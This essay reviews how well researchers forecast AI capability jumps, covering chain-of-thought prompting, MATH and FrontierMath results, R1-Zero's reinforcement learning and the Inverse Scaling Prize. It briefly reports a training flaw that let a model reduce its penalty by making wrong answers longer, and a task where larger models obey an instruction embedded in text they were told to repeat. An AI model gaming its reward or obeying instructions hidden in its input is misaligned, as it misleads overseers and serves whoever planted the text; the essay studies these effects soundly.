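OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, so the researchers could also follow which experts each token used. After the loss on a set of passages had levelled off, the routes that different passages took through the experts became more alike. This resembles the hidden progress in Nanda's network. The similarity of the routes also correlated strongly with benchmark results, and developers could calculate it from training text alone, which takes much less computation than testing every checkpoint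 on benchmarks.

It is doubtful that this is the same phenomenon. A model may reach a low loss on a passage it has seen at most once by combining other things it has learned, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies might have called that generalisation. They also focused on questions that the model answered correctly and consistently by the end of training, so accuracy on those questions had to rise at some point. Their test for memorisation compares each passage's loss with its loss at the final checkpoint, which a developer doesn't have during training.

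## Step-by-step reasoning and the jumps on mathematics benchmarks

In the summer of 2021, the best language model could solve about 7% of a well-known set of competition mathematics problems. A year later another model solved half of them, and by 2026 AI systems were settling questions that had been open for decades. Forecasters had made numerical predictions, so we can compare these with the results without relying on memory, which hindsight bias distorts.

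### A forecast for June 2022

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021). A model has to give the exact final answer, so guessing rarely works. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group had released the benchmark, opened a forecasting contest on MATH and three other benchmarks, with a prize pool of $5,000 for each. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind gave probabilities for the best score that any system would reach by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. In *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), Steinhardt compared the forecasts for June 2022 with the results.

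| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Classifying images altered to mislead | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The MATH result came from Minerva, a Google model. Google published it on the last day the forecasts covered, and if it had done so a day later, the forecasters would have looked much better. Both the MATH and MMLU results lay in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions.

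The limit Hypermind's software put on how wide a distribution people could enter doesn't explain the miss on MATH. Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record, commented on the review that without the limit the result would very likely still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores for 2026 using software without such limits. Samotsvety gave only about a one in four chance that scores would be above 50.3% in 2026. Steinhardt had expected less progress than the contestants did, and somebody had told his own group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond models' abilities.

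Hendrycks and colleagues found that larger models did only slightly better on MATH, and calculated that if the trend continued, a model would need about 10^35 parameters to score 40%. Minerva had 540 billion, about 2 × 10^23 times fewer. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that making a model write out a solution before its answer lowered its accuracy.

In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), Lewkowycz and colleagues trained PaLM further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages to make Minerva, which wrote out its solutions step by step. They got its highest scores by having it write many solutions to each problem and taking the most common answer.

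| Model | One solution per problem | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 8.8% | |
| Minerva, 8 billion | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| Minerva, 62 billion | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| Minerva, 540 billion | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The smallest Minerva beat a PaLM model 67 times its size. The extra training raised the largest Minerva's score by about 25 points, and voting added another 17. Extrapolating the trend in the MATH paper meant assuming that developers would keep using the same method with bigger models, but they changed the method.

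### Chain-of-thought prompting

One of those changes, chain-of-thought prompting, was only five months old. Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google described it in January 2022 in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Take the example question "A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 30. How many are left?" An ordinary prompt would give only the answer, "18", while a chain-of-thought prompt also includes the steps: "4 trays of 12 rolls make 48 rolls. 48 − 30 = 18. The answer is 18." After a few examples like this, the model writes out steps for a new question too.

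The team tested this on GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems that take two to eight steps. With eight worked examples in the prompt, PaLM's accuracy rose from 17.9% to 56.9%. A few months later, Kojima and colleagues got a similar effect without examples, using a version of GPT-3. Adding "Let's think step by step" after the question raised the model's GSM8K score from 10.4% to 40.7%.

Small models did not benefit from writing out their steps, and some did worse, because the steps they wrote were fluent but made no sense. In the 2022 catalogue of emergent abilities, writing out steps began to help on word problems with a LaMDA model of 68 billion parameters, trained with 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Researchers often cite this as a threshold of about 10^23 FLOP for step-by-step reasoning.

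Yet the 40-million-parameter LaMDA model trained on written steps learned eight-digit addition with about 1,500 times less computation. The comparison is not exact, because addition is easier than a word problem, but it suggests that the 10^23 FLOP figure applied to models that had to learn the method from a prompt.

### What written steps add

Two explanations of why step-by-step reasoning helps appeared in 2023. One is based on the fixed number of layers that a transformer passes its input through to produce each token (96 in GPT-3). Each layer can do many calculations in parallel, but when each stage of a calculation depends on the one before, the model can't complete more stages per token than it has layers. If it writes down an intermediate result, that result becomes part of the input for the next token, and the model can use all its layers again to continue the calculation.

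Feng, Zhang and colleagues proved in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot directly evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length unless its size grows impractically fast. They also showed that a transformer of constant size can do it by writing out steps. In their experiments, three-layer networks trained with steps were almost always right, while networks with up to five layers that had to answer immediately did badly on long expressions.

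In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how the number of reasoning steps affects which problems a transformer can solve. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can keep track of several cups being shuffled, or a similar process, for any number of moves. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

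An experiment in the original chain-of-thought paper fits this account. Models wrote a row of dots as long as the equations they would otherwise have written, and then gave the answer. The dots gave them more computation but no intermediate results to build on, and accuracy was about the same as when they wrote only the answer.

The other explanation is that training text tends to mention closely related facts together and distant ones apart, as Prystawski, Li and Goodman point out in *Why think step by step?* (2023). Few pages may connect a composer with the climate of the city where she was born, but many connect her with the city, and many others connect the city with its climate. A model that names the city first can use both connections.

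They tested this by training a small transformer on artificial data about linked variables. Each sample showed only a few neighbouring variables. Suppose A makes B 90% likely, and C is 80% likely with B and 10% likely without it. The probability of C given A is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 73%. If the model has never seen A and C together, its direct estimate tends towards C's overall frequency, which might be 45%. The model's estimates were much closer to the true probabilities when it first generated the variables in between. Generating them gave no such advantage when the training samples showed all the variables together.

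A forecaster could have known the premises of both accounts well before 2022, since researchers had published the transformer's design in 2017 and anyone could see how web pages group their facts. These premises imply that written steps should help on some problems. Ling and colleagues had already acted on that idea in 2017, when they trained models to write out their reasoning on algebra problems.

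But neither account gives the model size at which step-by-step reasoning starts to help. The theorems show what a network could compute with the right parameters, and they hold for networks with very few layers. Prystawski's network was also tiny compared with GPT-3. If anything, a forecaster who relied on these accounts would have expected small models to benefit too. It is also doubtful that GPT-3 failed on word problems with at most eight steps because it had too few layers.

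Predicting the jump would have required knowing how often a model of a given size writes a correct step. Because errors accumulate, a chain of reasoning steps helps only once the steps are reliable enough to beat a direct guess. If a model guesses right 5% of the time, a five-step chain beats guessing when each step is right more than 55% of the time. A researcher could have measured step accuracy on small models and extended the trend, but would still have had to assume that developers would train the next model in the same way.

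### The threshold moved

Developers soon trained models differently. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI, who created GSM8K, estimated by simple extrapolation that a model trained on its examples would need 10^16 parameters to score 80%. In *TinyGSM* (2023), Liu, Bubeck and colleagues reached 81.5% with two models of 1.3 billion parameters, one to write solutions and one to choose among them. The first scored 68.2% on its own. It was developed from a small Microsoft model whose original training took roughly 10^21 FLOP, about a hundredth of the supposed threshold.

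The small model learned from over 12 million practice problems with solutions written by GPT-3.5, a much larger model. The solutions were short computer programs, so the small model didn't have to do the arithmetic itself. Still, the result rules out 10^23 FLOP as a minimum for the model that does the reasoning.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on solutions written by R1, DeepSeek's much larger reasoning model. The small model then scored 83.9% on a subset of 500 MATH problems. It had far fewer parameters than the original chain-of-thought models, but Alibaba had trained its predecessor on 18 trillion tokens, which took about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP by the formula 6ND. The model was therefore below the threshold in parameters but not in compute.

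### The "aha moment"

These models learned from examples of good reasoning, but DeepSeek's paper on R1 also described R1-Zero, a model that improved without such examples. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had been trained only to predict text, and trained it further with reinforcement learning. For each problem, the model wrote a group of solutions. A program gave a reward for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. Training then made the tokens of solutions that scored above the group's average more probable and the tokens of those that scored below it less probable.

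On the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Its solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to recheck its work. In one solution, an intermediate version stopped partway through the algebra, wrote of an "aha moment" and went back over its steps. The team presented this as an example of sophisticated behaviour arising unexpectedly from simple rewards. OpenAI had already released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, in September 2024, but R1-Zero was more surprising because nobody had first shown it how to correct itself.

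Within weeks, Liu, Chen and colleagues at Sea AI Lab offered an explanation. They found that many base models already wrote phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" before any reinforcement learning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reported the same of DeepSeek-V3-Base itself. The models often checked their work and still gave a wrong answer.

They also found a flaw in the training formula that could lengthen solutions. The formula divided each solution's total reward or penalty by its number of tokens, so each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens received a tenth of the penalty it would have received in a wrong answer of 100 tokens. The model could therefore reduce its penalty by making wrong answers longer. When they removed this division, wrong answers grew less and accuracy did not fall, which suggests that the longer solutions were partly a side effect of the formula.

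Gandhi and colleagues, in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), gave a version of this explanation that a developer could check in advance. They gave two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, the same reinforcement learning on a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Before the reinforcement learning, Qwen already tended to check its results and backtrack, while Llama rarely did. When the team first trained Llama on examples of these habits, it caught up with Qwen after the same reinforcement learning. Examples with wrong final answers worked about as well, so the improvement came from the habits.

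Someone who had this explanation in 2024 could have sampled solutions from a base model, counted the self-corrections and predicted that reinforcement learning would make the useful ones more common, but they could not have calculated that the benchmark score would rise from 15.6% to 71.0%.

### New abilities or existing ones

If the base model sometimes corrects itself, reinforcement learning may only bring out abilities the model already has. Yue, Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University argued this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They gave base models and their trained versions many attempts at each problem, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up with dozens or hundreds of attempts and often solved more problems.

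Suppose, for example, that a base model solves one problem 5% of the time and another 2% of the time. With 256 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to 0, average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 3.5% to 45%, but the trained model can solve only one of the two problems.

Another result made the training signal look less important. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues rewarded a Qwen mathematics model at random, and its score on the 500 MATH problems still rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 points when they rewarded correct answers. Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing from random rewards. The Qwen model evidently already had useful behaviors that almost any such training would strengthen. Researchers have also found signs that the training text for Qwen models included some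 of the MATH problems, so results from these models are a poor basis for conclusions about others.

Yue's method has drawn good objections. Wen and colleagues (2025) pointed out that with hundreds of attempts, a base model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning. When they required the reasoning to be correct too, the trained models kept their lead. Nvidia researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and on more varied tasks, including logic puzzles (*ProRL*, 2025). It solved some problems that its base model failed on every attempt.

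In December 2025, Zhang, Neubig and Yue used artificial problems to control exactly what a model was trained on before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning extended what the model could do, even with 128 attempts allowed, when the problems were slightly beyond its existing range. It only made success more reliable on problems already within that range, and achieved little on problems far outside it. This accounts for much of the disagreement, since the earlier studies had used different models, problems and lengths of training.

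By 2026, trained models were solving problems whose solutions were not in any training text. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, list the disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July and ten further results in August. These results are hard to describe as abilities the base model already had, but they don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes that model to work on pre-training and alignment as well as reinforcement learning, so separating their effects would require the base model's results on the same problems.

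A model can gain what is practically a new ability to complete long proofs by becoming more reliable at steps it can already do. If a base model gets each of 200 steps right 95% of the time, it completes the whole proof about once in 28,000 attempts. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it succeeds in 82% of attempts.

The dispute matters for forecasting. If Yue and colleagues were right in general, a developer could give a base model a thousand attempts at each problem and learn roughly which problems reinforcement learning could make it solve reliably. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that this forecast would include too few problems whenever the developer chose training problems well.

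### FrontierMath Tier 4

Epoch AI, a research group, built FrontierMath because older tests such as MATH were becoming too easy for models. When it launched in November 2024, leading models solved under 2% of the problems. In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a harder set of 50 research-level problems. Mathematics professors and postdocs typically spent weeks developing each one, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Epoch warned on its website that AI might not solve some of them for decades.

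The best score at launch was about 5%. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gives it as 6.3%, or 3 of the 48 problems that Epoch kept private. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It also solved the last remaining problem that no AI had solved. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote that problem, told reporters that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own.

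The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that a revision in June 2026 corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43, of which 41 are private. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board as a result. Even if the best model of July 2025 had solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have scored at most 15 out of 41, or 37%, while Astra's score corresponds to 40 out of 41. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* also shows that the testers raised the token limit tenfold in November 2025. The higher limit helps later models somewhat, but long reasoning is part of what they had learned to do.

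Problems without known answers are still much harder. Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and gave five AI systems a budget of $300 for each. Astra solved two, and the other four solved none.

### Being wrong about the date

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and its risks, predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), he puts the actual figures at 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He foresaw the ability but expected it more than three years too late. The forecasters in Steinhardt's contest made the same kind of mistake. They expected models to score more than 50% on MATH by 2025, and Minerva reached that level three years early.

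The two kinds of mistake call for different remedies. Someone who never imagines an ability can't prepare for it, while someone who expects it later than it arrives may prepare too late. The surprises over chain-of-thought prompting and R1-Zero were closer to failures of imagination, because few people had thought to ask whether a sentence in a prompt could quadruple a score, or whether rewarding right answers would make a model check its work. In the benchmark forecasts, by contrast, everyone knew which ability to ask about.

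However, a predicted date can be so wrong that it is little better than no forecast for anyone making plans. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem on the scale of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions with a million-dollar reward each. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated, computer-checked solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Todd had given a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027.

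Nearly all the errors were underestimates of AI progress. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament*, a review by the Forecasting Research Institute, found that the 2022 participants, especially the superforecasters (people with an excellent record on other subjects), underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. Todd's review of the following years found the same. The main exception was AI company leaders, who were slightly too optimistic. *Hurtling through 2026*, from the AI newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026), reports that its author's January forecast of how long a software task AI could complete already looked too low by early March.

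### Trends and mechanisms

None of these contests assigned some people to extend trends and others to reason from mechanisms, so the evidence on which works better is indirect. Steinhardt's second forecast comes closest to a direct comparison, because he published his reasons. After Minerva, he predicted the June 2023 scores by combining overall trends with a list of specific changes that might raise scores. In *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022), he noted that the largest Minerva scored only 7 points higher than the 62-billion-parameter version, so increasing size alone would be an expensive way to improve.

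The next MATH result was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast distribution, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) then checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had expected the changes he listed to add about 14 points on MATH, but the score rose by about 19. He attributed some of the rise to a larger model, as he had expected, and about 8 points to training the model on its own correct step-by-step solutions. He had expected better chains of thought to help, but probably through better prompts. He had also forgotten that a larger model would train on more data. His list was useful but incomplete, and its errors partly cancelled out.

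The crowd forecast on the website Metaculus was slightly more accurate than Steinhardt's, but we don't know how its members reasoned. Superforecasters' initial forecasts in the 2022 tournament were much less accurate. Their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, which Steinhardt attributes to their failure to predict Minerva.

Simple trends have a mixed record, depending on what the forecaster extends. The calculations that gave 10^35 and 10^16 parameters extended a trend in model size with everything else held fixed, and they were wrong by enormous factors. Extending a trend in scores over time works better, because it includes the effect of methods nobody has thought of yet. A reader of Steinhardt's first review suggested looking at how quickly scores rise after researchers publish a new benchmark. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, scores had gone from 7.3%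 to 49% within a year. A forecaster could see from this, without a theory of reasoning, that MATH scores might also rise quickly.

Todd's errors also came partly from using trends badly. Progress had sped up after 2024, and his forecasts were often halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one, but the faster trend continued. He had also measured progress in percentage points, even though a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. He says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

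The Tier 4 scores show how much the second mistake matters. The best score was 6.3% in July 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 19% about four months later. Adding the same number of points per month gives about 51% for September 2026. The odds rose from 1 to 15 to about 1 to 4, a factor of 3.5. Multiplying the odds by 3.5 every four months gives about 84%, which is still too low but much closer to the actual 97.6%. This calculation was made afterwards from two noisy points, so it is not evidence that a forecaster would have chosen that method.

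Arguments about mechanisms were least reliable when people used them to set limits, and more reliable when people used them to identify sources of progress that would continue. Todd gave the Millennium problems so little chance of being solved partly because he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. In March 2025 he had argued that training on text, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and software that lets models act as agents would all continue to produce progress. They did, although the numbers he gave for them were too low.

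If progress continues at the same rate, a trend over time can give a reasonable estimate of when an ability will appear, even if nobody can explain the progress. The trend doesn't show at what scale the ability will appear, because the next improvement could come from a larger model, better data or another line in the prompt.

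## Explained failures that later reversed

Researchers have also tried to explain why models lack certain abilities. Such an explanation implies a prediction that models will keep failing for as long as the cause remains. Several failures that researchers had explained this way disappeared in larger models.

### Word in Context

In the Word in Context test, a model reads two sentences that contain the same word and decides whether the word has the same meaning in both. For example, "bank" has different meanings in "She sat on the river bank" and "The bank raised its fees". GPT-3 did no better than guessing (about 50%), even with 32 worked examples in the prompt, and Brown and colleagues could not find a phrasing that made it do well. BERT-Large, an older and much smaller model, scored 69.6% after extra training on the task.

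GPT-3 was also weak at some other tasks that involve comparing two pieces of text, such as deciding whether one sentence implies another. Brown and colleagues wrote that the differences between GPT-3 and models like BERT "could be a possible explanation for GPT-3's lagging few-shot performance" on Word in Context and a few other tasks. GPT-3 reads from left to right, so when it processes a word in the first sentence, it can't yet use the second. BERT is bidirectional, which means it uses the text on both sides of every word, and it learns by filling in gaps instead of predicting the next token. Brown and colleagues recommended trying a bidirectional model as large as GPT-3.

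This was a cautious suggestion, not a forecast that larger left-to-right models would fail. The paper says that scaling up pure text prediction "is likely to hit limits", but it doesn't name Word in Context as one of them.

Wei and colleagues point out in their paper on emergent abilities that PaLM, which also reads from left to right, scored above chance at 540 billion parameters. *UL2* (2022) reports that this version scored 59.1% without examples, while the version with 8 billion parameters scored 47.0%. The score jumped between 62 and 540 billion parameters, and extra data can't explain the difference because both of those models were trained on 780 billion tokens.

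The improvement was modest, and success at this size also depended on the prompt. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that another very large language model scored 49% with no examples in the prompt, 51% with one and 58% with several. GPT-3 had scored about 55% on a separate set of development questions, but not on the test set.

A left-to-right design may still be a handicap, since a bidirectional model of the same size might do better, but it does not rule the ability out. OpenAI could have discovered this in 2020 by giving a small GPT-3 extra training on the task. *Towards Better Few-Shot and Finetuning Performance with Forgetful Causal Language Models* (2022) reports that PaLM models with only 1 and 8 billion parameters scored 66.4% and 75.2% after such training, and a small GPT-3 would probably have learned the task too. Testing GPT-3 this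 way would not have shown how large a model had to be to succeed from a prompt alone.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

On some other tasks, scores fell as models grew. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe a contest they ran from June to October 2022 to collect such tasks, with up to $250,000 in prizes. Each entry included at least 300 questions and evidence that larger GPT-3 models did worse on them. The organisers then tested the questions on Anthropic and DeepMind models that contestants couldn't use, to check that the effect wasn't specific to GPT-3. They also paid people to answer a sample of the questions, because marking right answers as wrong could also make scores fall. On every winning task, people agreed with at least 98% of the official answers.

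Eleven of the 99 submissions won third prizes of $5,000. The organisers awarded no first or second prizes, partly because many tasks did not clearly show that the failure would matter in the real world. They proposed four causes for the falling scores.

| Proposed cause | Why larger models would do worse | Example | Winning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prior | They rely more on memorised text and less on the prompt | Ending "Absence makes the heart grow" with "fonder" when the prompt asks for "heavy" | 4 |
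| Unwanted imitation | They copy human mistakes more closely | Rejecting a valid argument that people often get wrong | 1 |
| Distractor task | They do an easier task that resembles the real one | Overlooking the "not" in "A beagle is not a type of…" | 4 |
| Misleading examples | They pick up an accidental pattern in the worked examples | Hindsight neglect | 2 |

### Hindsight neglect

In one hindsight neglect question, David can play a game in which he has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. He plays and wins $5. The model has to say whether he made the right decision. On average the game costs a player 0.94 × 50 − 0.06 × 5 = $46.70, so the right answer is no, even though David won.

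The question follows ten worked examples, all with correct answers. In these examples, the good bets win and the bad bets lose, so a model could get all ten right either by calculating the average result or by checking whether the player won. Only the first method works on the final question. Small models guessed, but those trained with more than about 10^22 FLOP began to score below 50%, apparently because they had learned the second method.

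OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows accuracy on one inverse scaling task falling across three sizes of GPT-3 and again for GPT-3.5, then rising to 100% for GPT-4. The report gives this as its example of abilities that "remain hard to predict", just after describing an accurate forecast of GPT-4's coding scores. McKenzie and colleagues replied that they weren't sure GPT-4 belonged to the same series as the earlier models, because OpenAI had published so little about it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Inverse scaling prize second round winners* wondered whether OpenAI had deliberately trained GPT-4 to avoid the mistake this task tests for, and suggested keeping half of such tasks secret in future.

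PaLM gives cleaner evidence, because Google had trained it before the contest opened. Yet *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses hindsight neglect to illustrate inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse, more than three years after GPT-4 got every question right.

### Results from larger models

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested PaLM on all 11 tasks. The largest PaLM model was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. The first version of the paper changed some of the contest's prompts, but a later version used their exact wording. The table shows PaLM's accuracy on the ten tasks that the contest scored as right or wrong, along with GPT-4 results from McKenzie and colleagues and from OpenAI.

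| Task | Proposed cause | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a sentence, errors included | Strong prior | 93% | 73% | 77% | 83% | |
| Change the end of a famous quote | Strong prior | 55% | 34% | 31% | 40% | Below chance |
| Use a new definition of a symbol | Strong prior | 72% | 65% | 57% | 44% | |
| Judge a valid argument | Unwanted imitation | 100% | 0% | 58% | 76% | Nearly perfect |
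| Answer a question containing "not" | Distractor task | 44% | 46% | 29% | 40% | |
| Round to significant figures | Distractor task | 41% | 38% | 27% | 60% | |
| Break a repeating pattern | Distractor task | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Mixed |
| Choose the more useful fact | Distractor task | 50% | 50% | 36% | 37% | Good |
| Hindsight neglect | Misleading examples | 47% | 20% | 45% | 88% | 100% |
| Algebra with repeated answers | Misleading examples | 22% | 40% | 45% | 91% | Nearly perfect |

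On six of these tasks, scores fell and then rose, a pattern researchers call U-shaped scaling, and on one other they rose throughout. Wei and colleagues counted performance as still getting worse on the remaining three and on an eleventh task, which the contest measured by loss.

McKenzie and colleagues pointed out that a rise at the end of the curve does not mean that a model has recovered. On three of the six U-shaped tasks (repeating sentences, changing quotes and answering questions with "not"), the larger PaLM models still did worse than small ones. The largest model beat the smallest on only three of the ten tasks in the table. But the comparison can be unfair to the large model. In the task about valid arguments, the right answer is always yes, so a small model can score 100% by saying yes to everything.

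The four causes fitted the falling scores well, but two of them also seem to imply that scores will keep falling. If larger models do worse because they memorise more text or imitate people more closely, even larger models should do worse still. This prediction failed on the argument task, where it implied that GPT-4, a larger model, would copy the human mistake even more closely. It has held up better for famous quotes, on which GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model.

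Something similar had already happened with TruthfulQA, a test of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Larger models gave fewer correct answers than smaller ones, and McKenzie and colleagues attributed this to imitation of misinformation in the training text. But Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, scored more than 20 points above chance. TruthfulQA's questions were chosen because GPT-3 did badly on them, just as the contest's tasks were chosen because larger GPT-3 models did worse on them. When a test is selected for one generation's failures, improvement in the next generation is less surprising. The declines in the contest were not simply due to random seeds, though, because most appeared in several families of models.

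### Why scores might fall and then rise

Wei and colleagues suggested that each task contains both a real task and a distractor task. Small models can't do either, so they guess. Medium-sized models can do only the distractor task, which leads them to the wrong answer. Large models can ignore the distractor and do the real task.

The arithmetic is simple for a question with two options. Suppose a model does the real task on a share t of the questions, does the distractor task on a share d, and guesses on the rest. If the distractor task always leads to the wrong answer, then

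accuracy = t + (1 − t − d)/2 = 1/2 + (t − d)/2

Suppose a model does the true task on some questions and gets them right, does a distractor task on others and gets them wrong, and guesses on the rest, where it is right 50% of the time. If it does the distractor task on 60% of questions and never does the true task, its accuracy is 20%, which is what PaLM scored on hindsight neglect with 8 billion parameters. If it does the distractor task on 10% and the true task on 86%, its accuracy is 88%, which is what PaLM scored with 540 billion.

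A falling score is also little help in predicting when accuracy will start to rise, because the formula depends only on the difference between t and d. A score of 20% could come from a model that never does the real task, or from one that does it on a fifth of the questions and the distractor task on the rest. The second model may be much closer to improving.

Having a model write out its reasoning can reveal a hidden ability. With one worked solution in the prompt, the PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored 91% on hindsight neglect, compared with 61% when the same example gave only the answer. Someone with access to this model could have seen that it could do the real task and guessed that a larger model would soon do it when answering directly. But on famous quotes, the same PaLM model scored 90% with written reasoning, and GPT-4 still did worse than chance when it answered directly.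 A hidden ability therefore doesn't guarantee that a larger model will give better direct answers.

The distractor account also implies that a worked example should help when the intended task and the distractor task give it different answers, because the example then shows which task to do. Wei and colleagues tested this on the four tasks where scores still fell as models grew. With one example in the prompt, scores became U-shaped on three of them and stayed about level on the fourth. McKenzie and colleagues found that examples helped on most tasks but lowered every tested model's score on rounding.

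### Whether the causes identified the tasks that would reverse

Attributing a failure to misleading examples was the best guide to later results. The largest PaLM did much better than the smallest on both tasks in that group, and GPT-4 got nearly everything right. But two tasks are too few to establish a rule. The strong-prior and distractor groups were no guide to PaLM's results, since two of the four tasks in each group turned upward.

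McKenzie and colleagues argue that a reversal makes sense for distractor tasks and misleading examples, because a capable enough model should eventually work out what the prompt is asking for. They found it harder to say whether to expect one for strong priors and unwanted imitation. The distinction is sensible, but they published it after the PaLM and GPT-4 results. They also say that nobody knows how to predict the scale at which performance on a given task will reverse.

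Wei and colleagues' version is even less specific. They called it speculative and listed a possible distractor for each of the 11 tasks, including the four that had not reversed. If scores on a task keep falling, a defender of the explanation can always say that the models aren't large enough yet.

After the organisers announced the final winners, one commenter on LessWrong did predict that performance on several of the remaining tasks would probably turn out to be U-shaped in larger models. He was right, but his main reason was that some first-round tasks had already reversed. He was extending that pattern and did not say which tasks would be next.

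The contest also included a reversal in the other direction, in the task it measured by loss. In that task, a model has to repeat or capitalise a sentence even if the sentence contains an instruction, such as to list the Seven Dwarves. Loss improved up to about 10^21 FLOP, as models learned to follow the examples, and then got worse as they began to obey the inserted instruction. A forecaster who had seen only the smaller models would have expected steady improvement. McKenzie and colleagues thought this problem would probably persist for as long as training doesn't distinguish instructions from other text.

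### Declines since 2025

Irregular trends are common outside the contest too. Lourie, Hu and Cho's *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that only 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale. It also found that the direction of a trend could depend on how researchers set up the test. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, scores went up and down in one study but improved steadily in another that used more answer options, among other differences. When researchers explain a decline, they may therefore be explaining a feature of the test.

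Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, found that accuracy can also fall as a model reasons for longer. They asked models very easy questions, such as how many fruits someone has if they have an apple and an orange, and added irrelevant statements about probabilities. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to about 85 to 90% as its reasoning got longer. With five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy was about 70% in its shortest answers and 30% in its longest.

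A model that is already confused may write more, so the R1 result doesn't prove that extra reasoning caused the mistakes. When the researchers set the reasoning length themselves, R1 no longer got worse with longer reasoning, but Claude Opus 4 still did. OpenAI's o3 was fairly stable, and on a version with irrelevant computer code it improved when they allowed it more reasoning. Gema and colleagues observed that models tried to use everything in the prompt. This may explain the errors, but a forecaster can't use it to predict which models will make them. The old contest tasks mostly showed no decline with longer reasoning, so the causes proposed for larger models don't simply apply to longer reasoning.

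Training can reverse this kind of decline as well. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes a model for answering questions about sound whose accuracy collapsed when it reasoned longer. Ordinary reinforcement learning made its results erratic. When the researchers also rewarded the quality of the reasoning, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. Adding a penalty for needless reasoning raised the peak to 77.1%, with only 35 to 40 tokens.

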